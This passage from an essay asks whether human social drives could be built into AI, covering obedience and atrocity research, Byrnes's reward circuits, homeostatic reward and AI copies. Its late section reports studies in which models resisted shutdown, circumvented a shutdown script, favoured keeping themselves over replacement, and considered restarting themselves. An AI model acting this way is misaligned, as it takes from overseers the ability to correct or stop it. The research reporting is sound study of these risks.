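| Victim in another room, as in 1963 | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant holds the victim's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two other apparent volunteers refuse to continue | 10% |
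| Someone else presses the switch | 93% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 3% |

In the last row, people could choose how much pain to cause, and almost all of them chose little. Enjoyment of suffering therefore can't explain the other results, which matters for anyone editing an AI's drives. The version with two rebels suggests that companions can also lead people away from cruelty.

Modern replications stop much earlier for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger's 2009 replication ended at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In a Polish replication by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017), 72 of 80 people reached the equivalent point. Most of Milgram's participants who passed 150 volts went to the end, but nobody can be sure that participants in the replications would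 have.

Gina Perry went through Milgram's recordings and papers for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter, who was supposed to give up after four prompts, often improvised and kept pressing people who had tried to stop. Many participants told Milgram that they had suspected a trick. Perry and colleagues later reanalysed an unpublished breakdown of the results by Milgram's assistant and found that people who fully believed in the shocks were more likely to refuse. The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. However, participants who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say afterwards that they had never believed the shocks were real.

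Two other psychologists, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, question whether this was obedience. They think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose. The script's fourth prompt, "You have no other choice, you must go on," was the closest to a plain order, and everyone who heard it in Burger's replication refused. This is weak evidence by itself, because only the most reluctant people heard that prompt. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) therefore gave different people different prompts in a milder online task, and found that appeals to the value of the research worked better than orders.

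If they are right, an AI without a tendency to submit to authority could still fail in this way if it admired the people running a project and wanted to contribute.

### The Stanford prison study

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo put 21 male students in a mock prison at Stanford University, 11 as guards and 10 as prisoners. About a third of the guards became increasingly aggressive, and Zimbardo ended the study after six days. He concluded that the role itself had made ordinary young men cruel.

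The Stanford prison experiment is poor evidence for that. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Thibault Le Texier, 2019) draws on the study's archives to show that the organisers told the guards what atmosphere to create and supplied many of the rules. The student acting as warden urged a reluctant guard to be tougher, and one of the harshest guards later said he had been playing a part. The study had no comparison group, and its advertisement mentioned prison life, which may have attracted unusual people. When Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) ran similar advertisements with and without those words, the people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression and lower on empathy.

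Haslam and Reicher ran their own mock prison for the BBC without telling the guards how to behave. Those guards were uneasy about their power, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them, so a uniform and a role evidently aren't enough to make people cruel.

### Victims as less than human, or as guilty

Many writers explain atrocities by dehumanisation, meaning that killers stop seeing their victims as people. One German killer whom Goldhagen quotes said, "The Jew was not acknowledged by us to be a human being." Albert Bandura and colleagues reported some experimental support in 1975. Students in their study gave stronger shocks to people they had overheard someone call animals.

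Critics doubt that this usually happens. The philosopher Kate Manne points out in *Down Girl* (2017) that people often humiliate and punish their victims, which makes little sense unless they think the victims have human minds. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over adds that propagandists also call their targets traitors and criminals, and only a person can be either. Another policeman in Goldhagen's evidence recalled believing that Jews were "criminals and subhumans", so he thought of them as guilty as well as less than human.

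Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that most violence is morally motivated: people think it is right to hurt others to protect their group, punish a wrong or defend a legitimate hierarchy. The Rwandan men who thought they were saving their wives and children fit this account well. The Mershon Center's *Sociologist Studies Mass Murder to Predict, Prevent Genocide* likewise describes perpetrators who often believe they are protecting family or nation from outsiders they consider dangerous or even subhuman.

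People also invent noble reasons afterwards, so killers' own accounts probably exaggerate the role of duty. But the two explanations may apply to different kinds of violence. In experiments by Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017), dehumanising a victim made people more willing to harm him for personal gain, but not as a moral punishment. Dehumanisation may therefore help explain looting, but an avenger may need to see his victim as a person who deserves to be harmed.

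### Refusers and rescuers

The same drives also allowed people to refuse. Heinz Buchmann, a lieutenant in Battalion 101 who ran a family business in Hamburg, said he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children. His superiors gave him other duties and eventually sent him home. He later explained that he could refuse because, unlike the career policemen, he didn't need a promotion.

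For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis. Rescuers were more likely than non-rescuers to have learned from their parents that moral duties extend to everyone. But 52% first helped mainly because a group they valued, such as a church or the resistance, expected it, while 37% acted mainly out of empathy and 11% mainly from principle. Approval and loyalty thus seem to have motivated rescuers as well as killers.

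Lee Ann Fujii interviewed Rwandans for *Killing Neighbors* (2009) and found that some men who killed with their group during the genocide helped Tutsi when they were alone. The company these men were in could change from one afternoon to the next, which is too short a time for their innate drives to have changed.

### Removing the rewards for enemies' suffering

Two of the four reward streams in Steven Byrnes's scheme concern enemies. *Schadenfreude Reward* makes people want to see their enemies suffer, and *Provocation Reward* makes people want to pick fights. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that both "can and should be omitted" from an AI.

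He thinks the brain's circuit has an innate setting that marks another person as friend (positive) or enemy (negative). His method, which is simple on paper, is for engineers to fix this setting so that it is always positive. The suffering of someone who would have been an enemy would then stop giving pleasure and instead produce a penalty through Sympathy Reward.

Suppose four policemen each shoot if the total reward is above zero. The numbers are invented.

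| Policeman | Reward from victims' suffering | Other rewards | Total | Total with nobody marked as an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates the victims | +3 | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| Wants his comrades' respect | −3 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| Thinks he is protecting his children | −3 | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Keeps his mind off the victims | −1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The change stops the first man, but the other three still shoot. Byrnes's own account of sympathy predicts something like this. In *Social drives 1*, he lists five ways in which sympathy can fail:

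- not thinking about the other person at all
- thinking about them without registering them as a person
- seeing them as an enemy
- seeing them as unimportant
- wrongly believing that they are fine

Fixing the setting removes only the third, and Sympathy Reward would still give the AI a motive to look away from suffering. (Whether an AI would register humans as people in the first place is a further problem.)

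Byrnes argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, out of sympathy for their victims and ordinary reasoning about how to help. I think he is right, but the same sympathy and reasoning could also lead to violence against innocent people if the AI were wrong about who the bully was, and removing spite wouldn't prevent that. A Rwandan father who wrongly believed that Tutsi were coming to kill his children could turn to violence out of sympathy for them, without enjoying it.

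There is still a good case for the edit. Goldhagen's evidence of beatings, volunteering and souvenir photographs is hard to explain unless the perpetrators took some pleasure in their victims' suffering. An AI that could not feel such pleasure would be much less likely to add gratuitous cruelty. It would also care what its victims thought of it, since Approval Reward applies to anyone it regards as a friend.

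The edit might prevent more deaths than the table suggests. The prisoners in Straus's survey admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. If 180,000 attackers killed at that rate, they accounted for about 126,000 of 500,000 deaths, and the remaining 20,000 or so soldiers, militiamen and zealots must have killed the other three-quarters. Removing hatred from that small group might have saved many people. But the group also had more guns and grenades, which may explain some of its higher killing rate, and the prisoners may have lied about how many people they killed.

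Engineers also might not be able to make the edit cleanly. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies, which would help. A reader of his *Notes* suspects that alliance and enmity develop together, and that a capable system would resist having them separated. Byrnes also worries that an AI that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people, because on his theory people understand a feeling in someone else partly by briefly simulating it. He suggests that the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or some workaround that doesn't copy the brain.

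He doesn't claim the edit would be enough. He tentatively favours an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would ideally check whether the supposed invaders existed and wouldn't mind annoying its companions by saying they didn't. A small French study gives this some support. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) assessed the personalities of 66 people who had taken part in a version of Milgram's experiment staged as a television game show, and found that the more agreeable and conscientious participants had given stronger shocks. An AI like this would be harder to recruit into a massacre, but it would also be harder to recruit into a rescue if the Oliners are right about why most rescuers first helped.

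## Can rewards tied to a body work in an AI without one?

Food is rewarding to a hungry person and slightly unpleasant to a full one. Many other human rewards also depend on the state of the body, so engineers who copied them into an AI without a body would have to make them depend on something else. Even social rewards, such as praise, may depend on the body. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a person's own bodily feelings to recognise what other people feel, so an AI might need a substitute for those feelings.

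### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for rewards of this kind. They treat the body as a set of levels, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a *set point* that the body tries to maintain. The further the levels are from their set points, the greater the animal's need, D. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces that need:

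r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose there is only one level, h, with a set point of 10. Need, D, is the square of the distance between h and the set point, so D = (10 − h)². A meal raises h by 3.

| Level before the meal | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth nine times as much at level 4 as at level 8, and at level 10 it is a punishment.

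Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards over time also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it cares less about later rewards than about immediate ones. Without that condition, an agent would have no reason to avoid starving on the way to a set point. For example, going straight from level 4 to level 10 earns 36. Starving down to level 1 first loses 45, and eating back up to 10 then earns 81, for the same total of 36. If the second step counts for only 90% as much as the first, the detour totals 27.9, so the agent goes straight to 10.

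In the versions of the formula that Keramati and Gutkin think fit animal behaviour, one large need also makes relief from another less rewarding. For example, if D is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances, closing a gap of 2 gives a reward of 4 when every other level is at its set point, but only about 0.85 when another level is 3 away. An AI that was never hungry, cold or tired might therefore find its remaining drives more compelling than people do. This assumes that social needs combine with bodily ones in the same way, but the formula was written for physiology.

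### What could stand in for the level?

A robot has some obvious substitutes for bodily needs. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger and an overheated motor to being too hot, and points out that a Roomba already drives itself back to its charger. An AI in a data centre has no battery, but engineers could use its supply of computing power, or invent a number for how full a virtual stomach is. The formula rewards whatever moves the chosen level towards its set point, so the choice would affect what the AI came to want.

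| Stand-in for the level | What the AI might learn to want |
|---|---|
| A robot's battery charge | Chargers and a reliable electricity supply |
| Computing power available to it | A supply that nobody can cut off |
| Food in a virtual stomach | Virtual food, or a way to edit the number |
| A score that rises when people thank it | Thanks, however it gets them |

An AI could have the formula for hunger exactly right and still learn little of what a child learns from being hungry. The girl with the lentil soup was fed by a grandmother who loved her and liked to see her eat, while a robot charges from a socket. If engineers built a robot that only people could recharge, it would have a reason to stay near people and keep them willing to help, but it could do both without caring how they felt.

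### Machines that can be damaged

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) proposes giving robots bodily needs. The robots would have to keep their own bodies in working order, and all their other goals would serve self-preservation. The paper also suggests building them from soft materials. Man and Damasio hope that such machines would have something equivalent to feelings, and might care about what they do.

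Mind Matters (2020) quotes them as expecting that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed." That would help designers who can't write human values down. But a machine whose main goal is its own survival might discover values that don't include concern for people, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Damasio and others have since tried to explain why such a machine would care about anyone else. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that can suffer irreversible damage. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, the agent needs to keep many options open. This means seeking empowerment, or influence over future events, which Jacob Cannell also emphasises. Other agents can widen or narrow its options,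 so it often benefits from keeping them healthy and capable. The agent also has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. If it learns to treat whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself, it may come to protect a dependable partner too.

In the argument about options, care is a means to the agent's own survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues say cooperation benefits agents that depend on one another enough, which leaves open what happens when they don't. Care would last longer if the partner actually became part of the self, but this idea is more speculative. The researchers outline a way to study both ideas with reinforcement learning but don't report an experiment.

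### Sharing another agent's need

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, ran experiments with agents that have needs. The simplest experiment imitates a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two simulated agents need food, but only one can get it. At each step, that agent either eats or passes food to its partner. Each agent's energy has a 10% chance of falling from high to low at every step. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

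Agents with only their own needs rarely passed any food, and letting them see the partner's energy didn't help. The researchers then added half of the partner's need to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner).

With this coupling, the agent kept itself and its partner fed. It passed food often and indiscriminately when it couldn't see the partner's energy level, but was more selective when it could, passing food when the level was low.

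In the earlier example, suppose the agent is at level 8, its partner is at level 4, and there is one meal worth 3. The agent gets a reward of 3 for eating the meal and half of its partner's 27, or 13.5, for passing it on, so it shares. If both are at level 4, eating gives the agent 27, so it keeps the meal. An AI that never needed food would have no such conflict, so lacking a body could make it a more reliable carer. It would also stop feeding its partner at the set point, since a meal at level 10 would give it a reward of -4.5. That is better than an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible. But engineers would have to decide what a person's set points are, and a prisoner who is warm and well fed might be at all of them, which would leave the AI with no reward for helping further.

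Yoshida and Man also tested agents that needed each other. In a two-dimensional world, either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. This is only weak evidence against the idea that vulnerability alone produces care, because each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps and gave almost no weight to anything that far ahead. Christov-Moore and colleagues are concerned with agents that plan over long periods.

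In most of these experiments, the agent received its partner's state directly. In others, Yoshida and Man made the agent infer it. A fixed rule converted each agent's energy into an outward "expression", a set of five numbers. The agent learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. The table shows how long both agents survived, on average, in a task where one had to carry food to the other.

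| | Learned to read expressions | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the partner's need, no coupling | 342 steps | 295 steps |
| Coupling only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,812 steps | 1,182 steps |

Coupling helped even when the agent's reading of expressions was random. This surprised the researchers, but those results varied widely. The agent could learn to read expressions because both agents produced them by the same rule, as members of one species roughly do. An AI and a human don't share such a rule, so an AI couldn't learn what a human grimace means from its own low battery.

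### How can a fixed circuit recognise a learned concept?

People also have to understand one another, which raises the symbol grounding problem again. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. As with Marblestone's idea of Yann LeCun, Byrnes's genes couldn't have wired his understanding of the remark to the circuit that should respond to it.

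Learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because a learning system needs a signal to indicate when it is right, and that signal would itself have to recognise an insult. Byrnes accepts that one could respond by dropping the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, as many evolutionary psychologists would.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He finds it easy to see how evolution made people want food that smells good, because smell detects chemicals and genes can connect a sensor to the neurons that carry reward. But people have no sensor for their standing in society, which the brain has to work out from many pieces of information. Sutskever thinks evolution nevertheless built in the desire for good standing, and did so quickly and very reliably.

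Sutskever guessed that genes might specify a location in the brain and reward whatever happens there, since brain regions are in roughly the same place in most people. He rejected this because some children have had half their brain removed, and the missing regions developed in the remaining half. He said he knew of no good hypothesis.

### Byrnes's proposed circuit

Byrnes hypothesizes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that genes can build some crude detectors and leave the rest to learning, without having to find the concept themselves. Goslings, for example, choose something to follow much as ducklings do. A crude detector would pick out the object, and a learning circuit would store its appearance and then stop learning.

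The human version has more steps. Suppose your friend Zoe walks in looking worried.

1. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to her face, voice or walk. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person".
2. Small learning circuits, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, link this signal to your concept of Zoe. Later, just thinking about her can switch it on.
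3. The detectors also pull your attention to Zoe. This way the predictors learn about her and not about whatever you were daydreaming about.
4. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws your attention away from your own body. Your cortex's concepts for feelings can then settle on whatever fits Zoe, which is worry. Another predictor, trained on your own feelings, passes this on to the Steering Subsystem in a form it can use.
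5. The friend-or-enemy setting turns her worry into a penalty for you, because Zoe is a friend.
6. Your own arousal makes the effect larger or smaller. You may like your boss and your neighbour equally, but your boss's feelings affect you more because more is at stake.

The same circuit would also produce Approval Reward. It responds strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says hello, which is usually when they are thinking about you. If they are pleased at that moment, they are often pleased with you, so you learn to want them to like you.

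Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the changes in attention. He calls the complete circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best", and can only guess where in the brain some of its parts are. Rats sometimes free trapped rats, but only those they feel friendly towards, which fits the theory. But Byrnes points out that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require such a complex circuit.

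If the circuit exists, two identical copies could still produce different values. Byrnes thinks the balance between compassion and the wish for approval depends on when in life the circuit fires. He imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly when someone speaks to her. She ends up caring a lot about being liked and less about how others feel. An AI that spent its early life answering questions would resemble Phoebe, because nearly everyone it met would be addressing it. An AI that only watched films of people might develop sympathy but no interest in approval.

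The circuit also depends on already having feelings. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man get punched in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with "my stomach is getting punched", so it triggers a weak version of the cringe that the second thought would. An AI with no stomach would have no such cringe to trigger. People who have never felt pain seem to recognise it in others in a different way, but they have still felt fear and grief, which an AI might never have felt.

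### Three ingredients for an AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes lists what engineers would need in order to build something like this circuit into an AI. They would first need the AI to have concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can find them. He considers three ways to do this:

- **Copy the emotions.** The AI has human-like feelings, learns concepts for them, and applies these concepts to people, as in the brain.
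- **Find the concepts and label them.** The AI watches a great many videos of people and forms its own concepts of their emotions. Programmers then use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, to locate each concept and attach a label.
- **Build the concepts by hand.** Programmers write this part of the AI's model of the world themselves.

Byrnes suspects that building the emotions by hand doesn't make sense. Listing emotions is easy, but the AI has to learn how sadness relates to faces, voices, funerals and everything else, which is the difficult part. Copying the emotions would require a detailed account of how human feelings and moods work, which doesn't exist. He thinks such an account would also help the other two methods. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain might make copying possible, but interpreting it would take an enormous amount of work.

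Byrnes leans towards finding and labelling, which would let an AI without a body respond to feelings it had never had. But if everyone who was sad in the videos was also crying, programmers might label the concept of crying instead of sadness, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right instead of finding the coin. Labels can also go out of date as the AI learns. And Byrnes isn't sure the method fits with his desire-first route to honesty, which might work only if the AI itself has human-like emotions.

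Second, the AI must use these concepts when it meets or thinks about people. It could have an excellent concept of sadness and never apply it to the person in front of it. The only plausible plan Byrnes can think of is to imitate the brain, with detectors for faces and speech and some reward for paying attention to people. Ordinary machine learning can already supply good detectors.

Finally, thoughts about people's feelings have to produce the rewards. Watching videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires people who react to the AI itself. Byrnes suggests plain conversation, in which someone asks the AI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does. Programmers could use face recognition software to choose whose approval counts. Even without a body, the AI would then have a place among people who respond to it, which a body normally provides.

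### Which beings would the AI care about?

Detectors make mistakes, and here the mistakes would affect which beings the AI cares about. The detector might miss a person, leaving the AI as indifferent to her suffering as most people are to the suffering of bacteria. It might also respond to things that aren't people. Byrnes worries about an AI that uses resources for the welfare of teddy bears when it could have used them for humans.

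The innate detectors humans have for other people evolved among people who could see, hear and touch one another. An AI might know many people only through text, with no face or voice to set off its detectors, while a cartoon character or talking doll could set them off easily. Suppose that in one day an AI's cameras pick up 100 people and 900 likenesses, such as dolls, posters and animated characters. If its detector responds to 95% of the people and 10% of the likenesses, it will respond to 95 people and 90 likenesses.

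Learning could correct many of these errors, since a capable AI would know that a doll has no feelings. But such knowledge doesn't always determine what people care about. Some people care about flies and others don't, and Byrnes notes that someone may start caring about bees after reading a blog post or because their friends do. He also speculates that until roughly 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East, who fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, people with much the same detectors as ours once had very different views about what counts as a person.

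Researchers also disagree about whom an AI *should* care about. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI to care about people specifically. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life, because the AI will be sentient itself. He thinks people empathise with animals because the brain models others with the same circuit it uses to model itself.

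Dwarkesh Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny part of what such an AI cared about. Sutskever agreed that his criterion might not be the best. His explanation of empathy makes the problem worse, because an AI that understood others by comparing them with itself would understand other AIs most easily. It might then favor other AIs over humans, much as the wolves were generous to their own pack.

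### Do different bodies rule out shared values?

Ali Minai, a computer engineer, thinks the problem would remain even if the detectors worked. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that an animal's values depend on how it perceives the world, what drives it has and what its body lets it do. Psychologists use the term *affordances* for the actions that an animal's surroundings make possible for it. For example, a bird can land on a branch, while a person can burn it. An AI might be able to copy its own mind or act directly on computer networks, and it might never experience hunger, injury or kinship as animals do. Minai concludes that humans and such AIs would typically have no common framework for agreeing on values, just as humans have none with other animals.

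The comparison with animals also suggests that copying human drives into an AI should help, because shared drives seem to let creatures with very different bodies understand each other. Minai says people understand why a bird flies off or a bee stings because they too run from danger and fight back, and he attributes this largely to drives that evolution gave to both. He recommends making AIs more like animals in their design and drives, and teaching them values in stages from the start. He thinks the best result available is an AI whose behaviour is nearly always acceptable to nearly everyone.

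People with atypical bodies are evidence against the strongest version of his claim. Kim has never felt touch but understands expressions that come from it. But an AI could understand a value without holding it. It could learn from books and conversation that people hate being tied down, and predict exactly when they would object. If it had never had a body that somebody could restrain, its concern about restraining people would have to come entirely from sympathy or respect for their wishes, and those depend on social drives that engineers don't yet know how to build.

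## What becomes of drives tied to death, family and time in an AI that copies and does not age?

Human drives evolved in animals that grow up among relatives, have a few children and die within about a century. Engineers could back up an AI, run a thousand copies of it at once and keep it going indefinitely. If they gave it human drives, those about danger, relatives and the future would operate in conditions no human ancestor faced.

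### Fear of injury and fear of death

A newborn cries when a nurse pricks her heel, but she doesn't know that people die. Children gradually learn, mostly between about four and ten, that death is permanent and will happen to them. Avoiding injury is therefore innate, while the wish not to die seems to be largely learned. Geoffrey Miller, however, thinks genes could produce a fear of death directly.

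An AI with copied pain circuits might flinch from damage to a robot body but not mind being deleted. It could still learn to avoid deletion if it wanted to cure a disease or see its friends, since it can't do either once it stops running. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that many different goals give an agent a reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals. If one of them is to respect people's wishes, letting people switch it off may serve its goals better overall.

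Some psychologists think that knowing about death supports much of what people value. According to *terror management theory*, people cope with the thought of dying by holding on to their culture's view of the world. If the theory is right, an AI that never expected to die would lack one reason people have for keeping to shared values. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to think about either their own death or watching television. Those who thought about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

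A large replication, *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), analysed data from 1,550 people at 17 American laboratories and couldn't reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) gives the overall effect as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Critics replied that the effect reappeared if one counted only labs with at least 40 people in each condition. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 ways of deciding whom to include, and most gave evidence against an effect. In a shorter account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff add that the labs collected their data around the 2016 US presidential election, and that one of the original researchers would not have run the study then.

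The theory still has some support. *Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries, found that researchers can reliably get people to think about death, though that is only the first step in the theory. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some of the reported effects on people's attitudes are real but that many may be spurious. On this evidence, an AI without a fear of death probably wouldn't lose its other values. But the experiments reminded people of death for only a few minutes, and nearly all the participants had known for years that they would die.

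### What could death mean for a program?

When a person dies, her body, memories and plans all stop together. For software, these can stop separately. Engineers might delete one copy of a model but keep another, end a conversation but keep the model, or retrain the model to pursue different goals.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether it matters which of these a model regards as itself. For each of five answers to what "I" refers to, they trained five language models on 1,200 short dialogues giving that answer. The dialogues stated when the "I" would end but expressed no wish to survive and no view on whether ending was bad. They then asked each model whether it approved of various changes.

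| What "I" refers to | When it ends | Rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Accepts replacement by an identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (its learned numbers) | No copy of the weights exists | 45 | 74% |
| One running process | That process stops | 52 | 11% |
| The model's family of versions | No member is left | 27 | 74% |
| Its goal | No system pursues the goal | 8 | 95% |
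| Its preferences | Nothing has those preferences | 24 | 84% |

Before this training, the models accepted replacement by an identical copy 47% of the time. Models that identified with their weights often refused to let a maintainer delete every copy of them, but usually agreed to a shutdown if the same weights were running elsewhere. If the replacement was an unrelated model, they agreed only 18% of the time.

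The models differed only in what they had read about themselves, yet they ended up protecting different things. An AI with a copied drive to avoid harm might likewise learn what counts as harm to itself from its developers' descriptions. Hao and Ho attribute the results to the logic of each self-concept. Another possible explanation is the large amount of human writing the models had read, in which people usually dread their own end. A brain-like AGI raised without that writing might learn that it would end when a process stopped and see nothing wrong with this. The experiment recorded only the models' choices between written options, not their actions.

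### Do today's models resist shutdown?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by ordering them to stop in the middle of programming and other computer tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol never exceeded 0.3%.

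When the models gave a reason for carrying on, it was usually that the order looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. A wish to survive was not among the common reasons, though many responses gave no reason. Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate of carrying on rose from 0% to 23% on one set of tasks. Too much obedience can also be a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake stop orders that the researchers had hidden in files.

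Earlier results looked more alarming. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which a model's request for the next maths problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the 13 models got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, those models stopped resisting. The models seem to have been trying to finish the work they had been given.

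Models show some bias when they are asked about their own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the same test scores twice, once with the model playing the system in use and once with it playing a better-scoring candidate to replace that system. In more than 40% of scenarios, most models argued for keeping the old system when they played it and for replacing it when they played the candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. Some of the bias may come from models playing the assigned part too well. But it fell when the researchers described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system, from 77% to 68% in one Qwen model and from 33% to 17% in a version that reasoned at length first.

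Models also behave in ways that are harder to classify. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal OpenAI model that read in a chat that its instance was about to be shut down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea and left handover notes. It also warned the researchers about the interruption, asked them for a missing access key, and then moved itself to the new system. A conscientious employee might do most of this to keep work going during a move, so it may not show a drive for self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, partly because the scenarios in the studies it reviews may have prompted the behaviour.

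Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to have changed how it retires models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement in fictional tests, especially when the new model didn't share its values. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and it interviews models before retiring them. In Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model says it is "at peace" with retirement but hopes its "spark" will endure. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* welcomes the promise as a precedent but considers it philosophically doubtful as a direct remedy. Keeping the weights would matter a lot to a model that identified with them, but not at all to one that identified with a single conversation.

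### Siblings and exact copies

Biologists have a simple rule for when evolution favours helping a relative, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964:

rB > C.

C is the number of offspring the helper loses, and B is the number the relative gains. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the relative carries the same gene because both inherited it from a recent ancestor. A gene that makes people help their siblings loses C copies through the helper and gains rB copies, on average, through the sibling, so it spreads if rB is greater than C.

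| Relative | r | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Identical twin or exact copy | 1 | More than 1 |

Copies of an AI would not necessarily make almost any sacrifice for each other. Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread over many generations, but nobody's brain calculates how closely two people are related. Engineers who copied the human reward function would copy whatever the brain uses to tell who is family, which seems to be a set of rough cues.

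Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) found two such cues in a study of adult siblings. The first was having seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, which older siblings usually had. Younger siblings couldn't have seen this, so their cue was how many years the two had lived together as children. These cues predicted how many favours people did for a sibling, how willing they were to donate a kidney, and how disgusting they found the idea of incest. The cues can be wrong. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in the same group hardly ever married each other.

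Suppose engineers copy an AI after its upbringing. The two copies remember the same childhood, but they never lived together and neither saw anyone look after the other. A human kin detector that relied on these two cues would treat the copy as a stranger, even though their relatedness is total (r = 1). If the engineers instead raised several AIs together from the start, each might come to treat the others as siblings. An AI that spent its early years with humans might likewise come to treat them as family, which could benefit people.

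Identical twins are the closest human case to an AI and its copies. They share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share half on average. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Nancy Segal found in her doctoral research that nearly all identical pairs finished a joint puzzle, compared with about half of fraternal pairs. In a later study with Scott Hershberger, identical twins also cooperated more than fraternal twins in a game that rewarded betrayal. The identical twins may have done better on the puzzle because they think alike and work at the same speed, rather than because they are more closely related. Identical twins also marry different people and keep separate bank accounts, so they don't treat each other as interchangeable.

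The magazine also describes Delia and Begoña, identical twins whom a Spanish hospital separated by mistake in 1973. When they met 28 years later, they said they immediately felt a strong connection. They had not grown up together, so resemblance itself may act as a cue, though by then they also knew or suspected that they were sisters.

### Societies of copies

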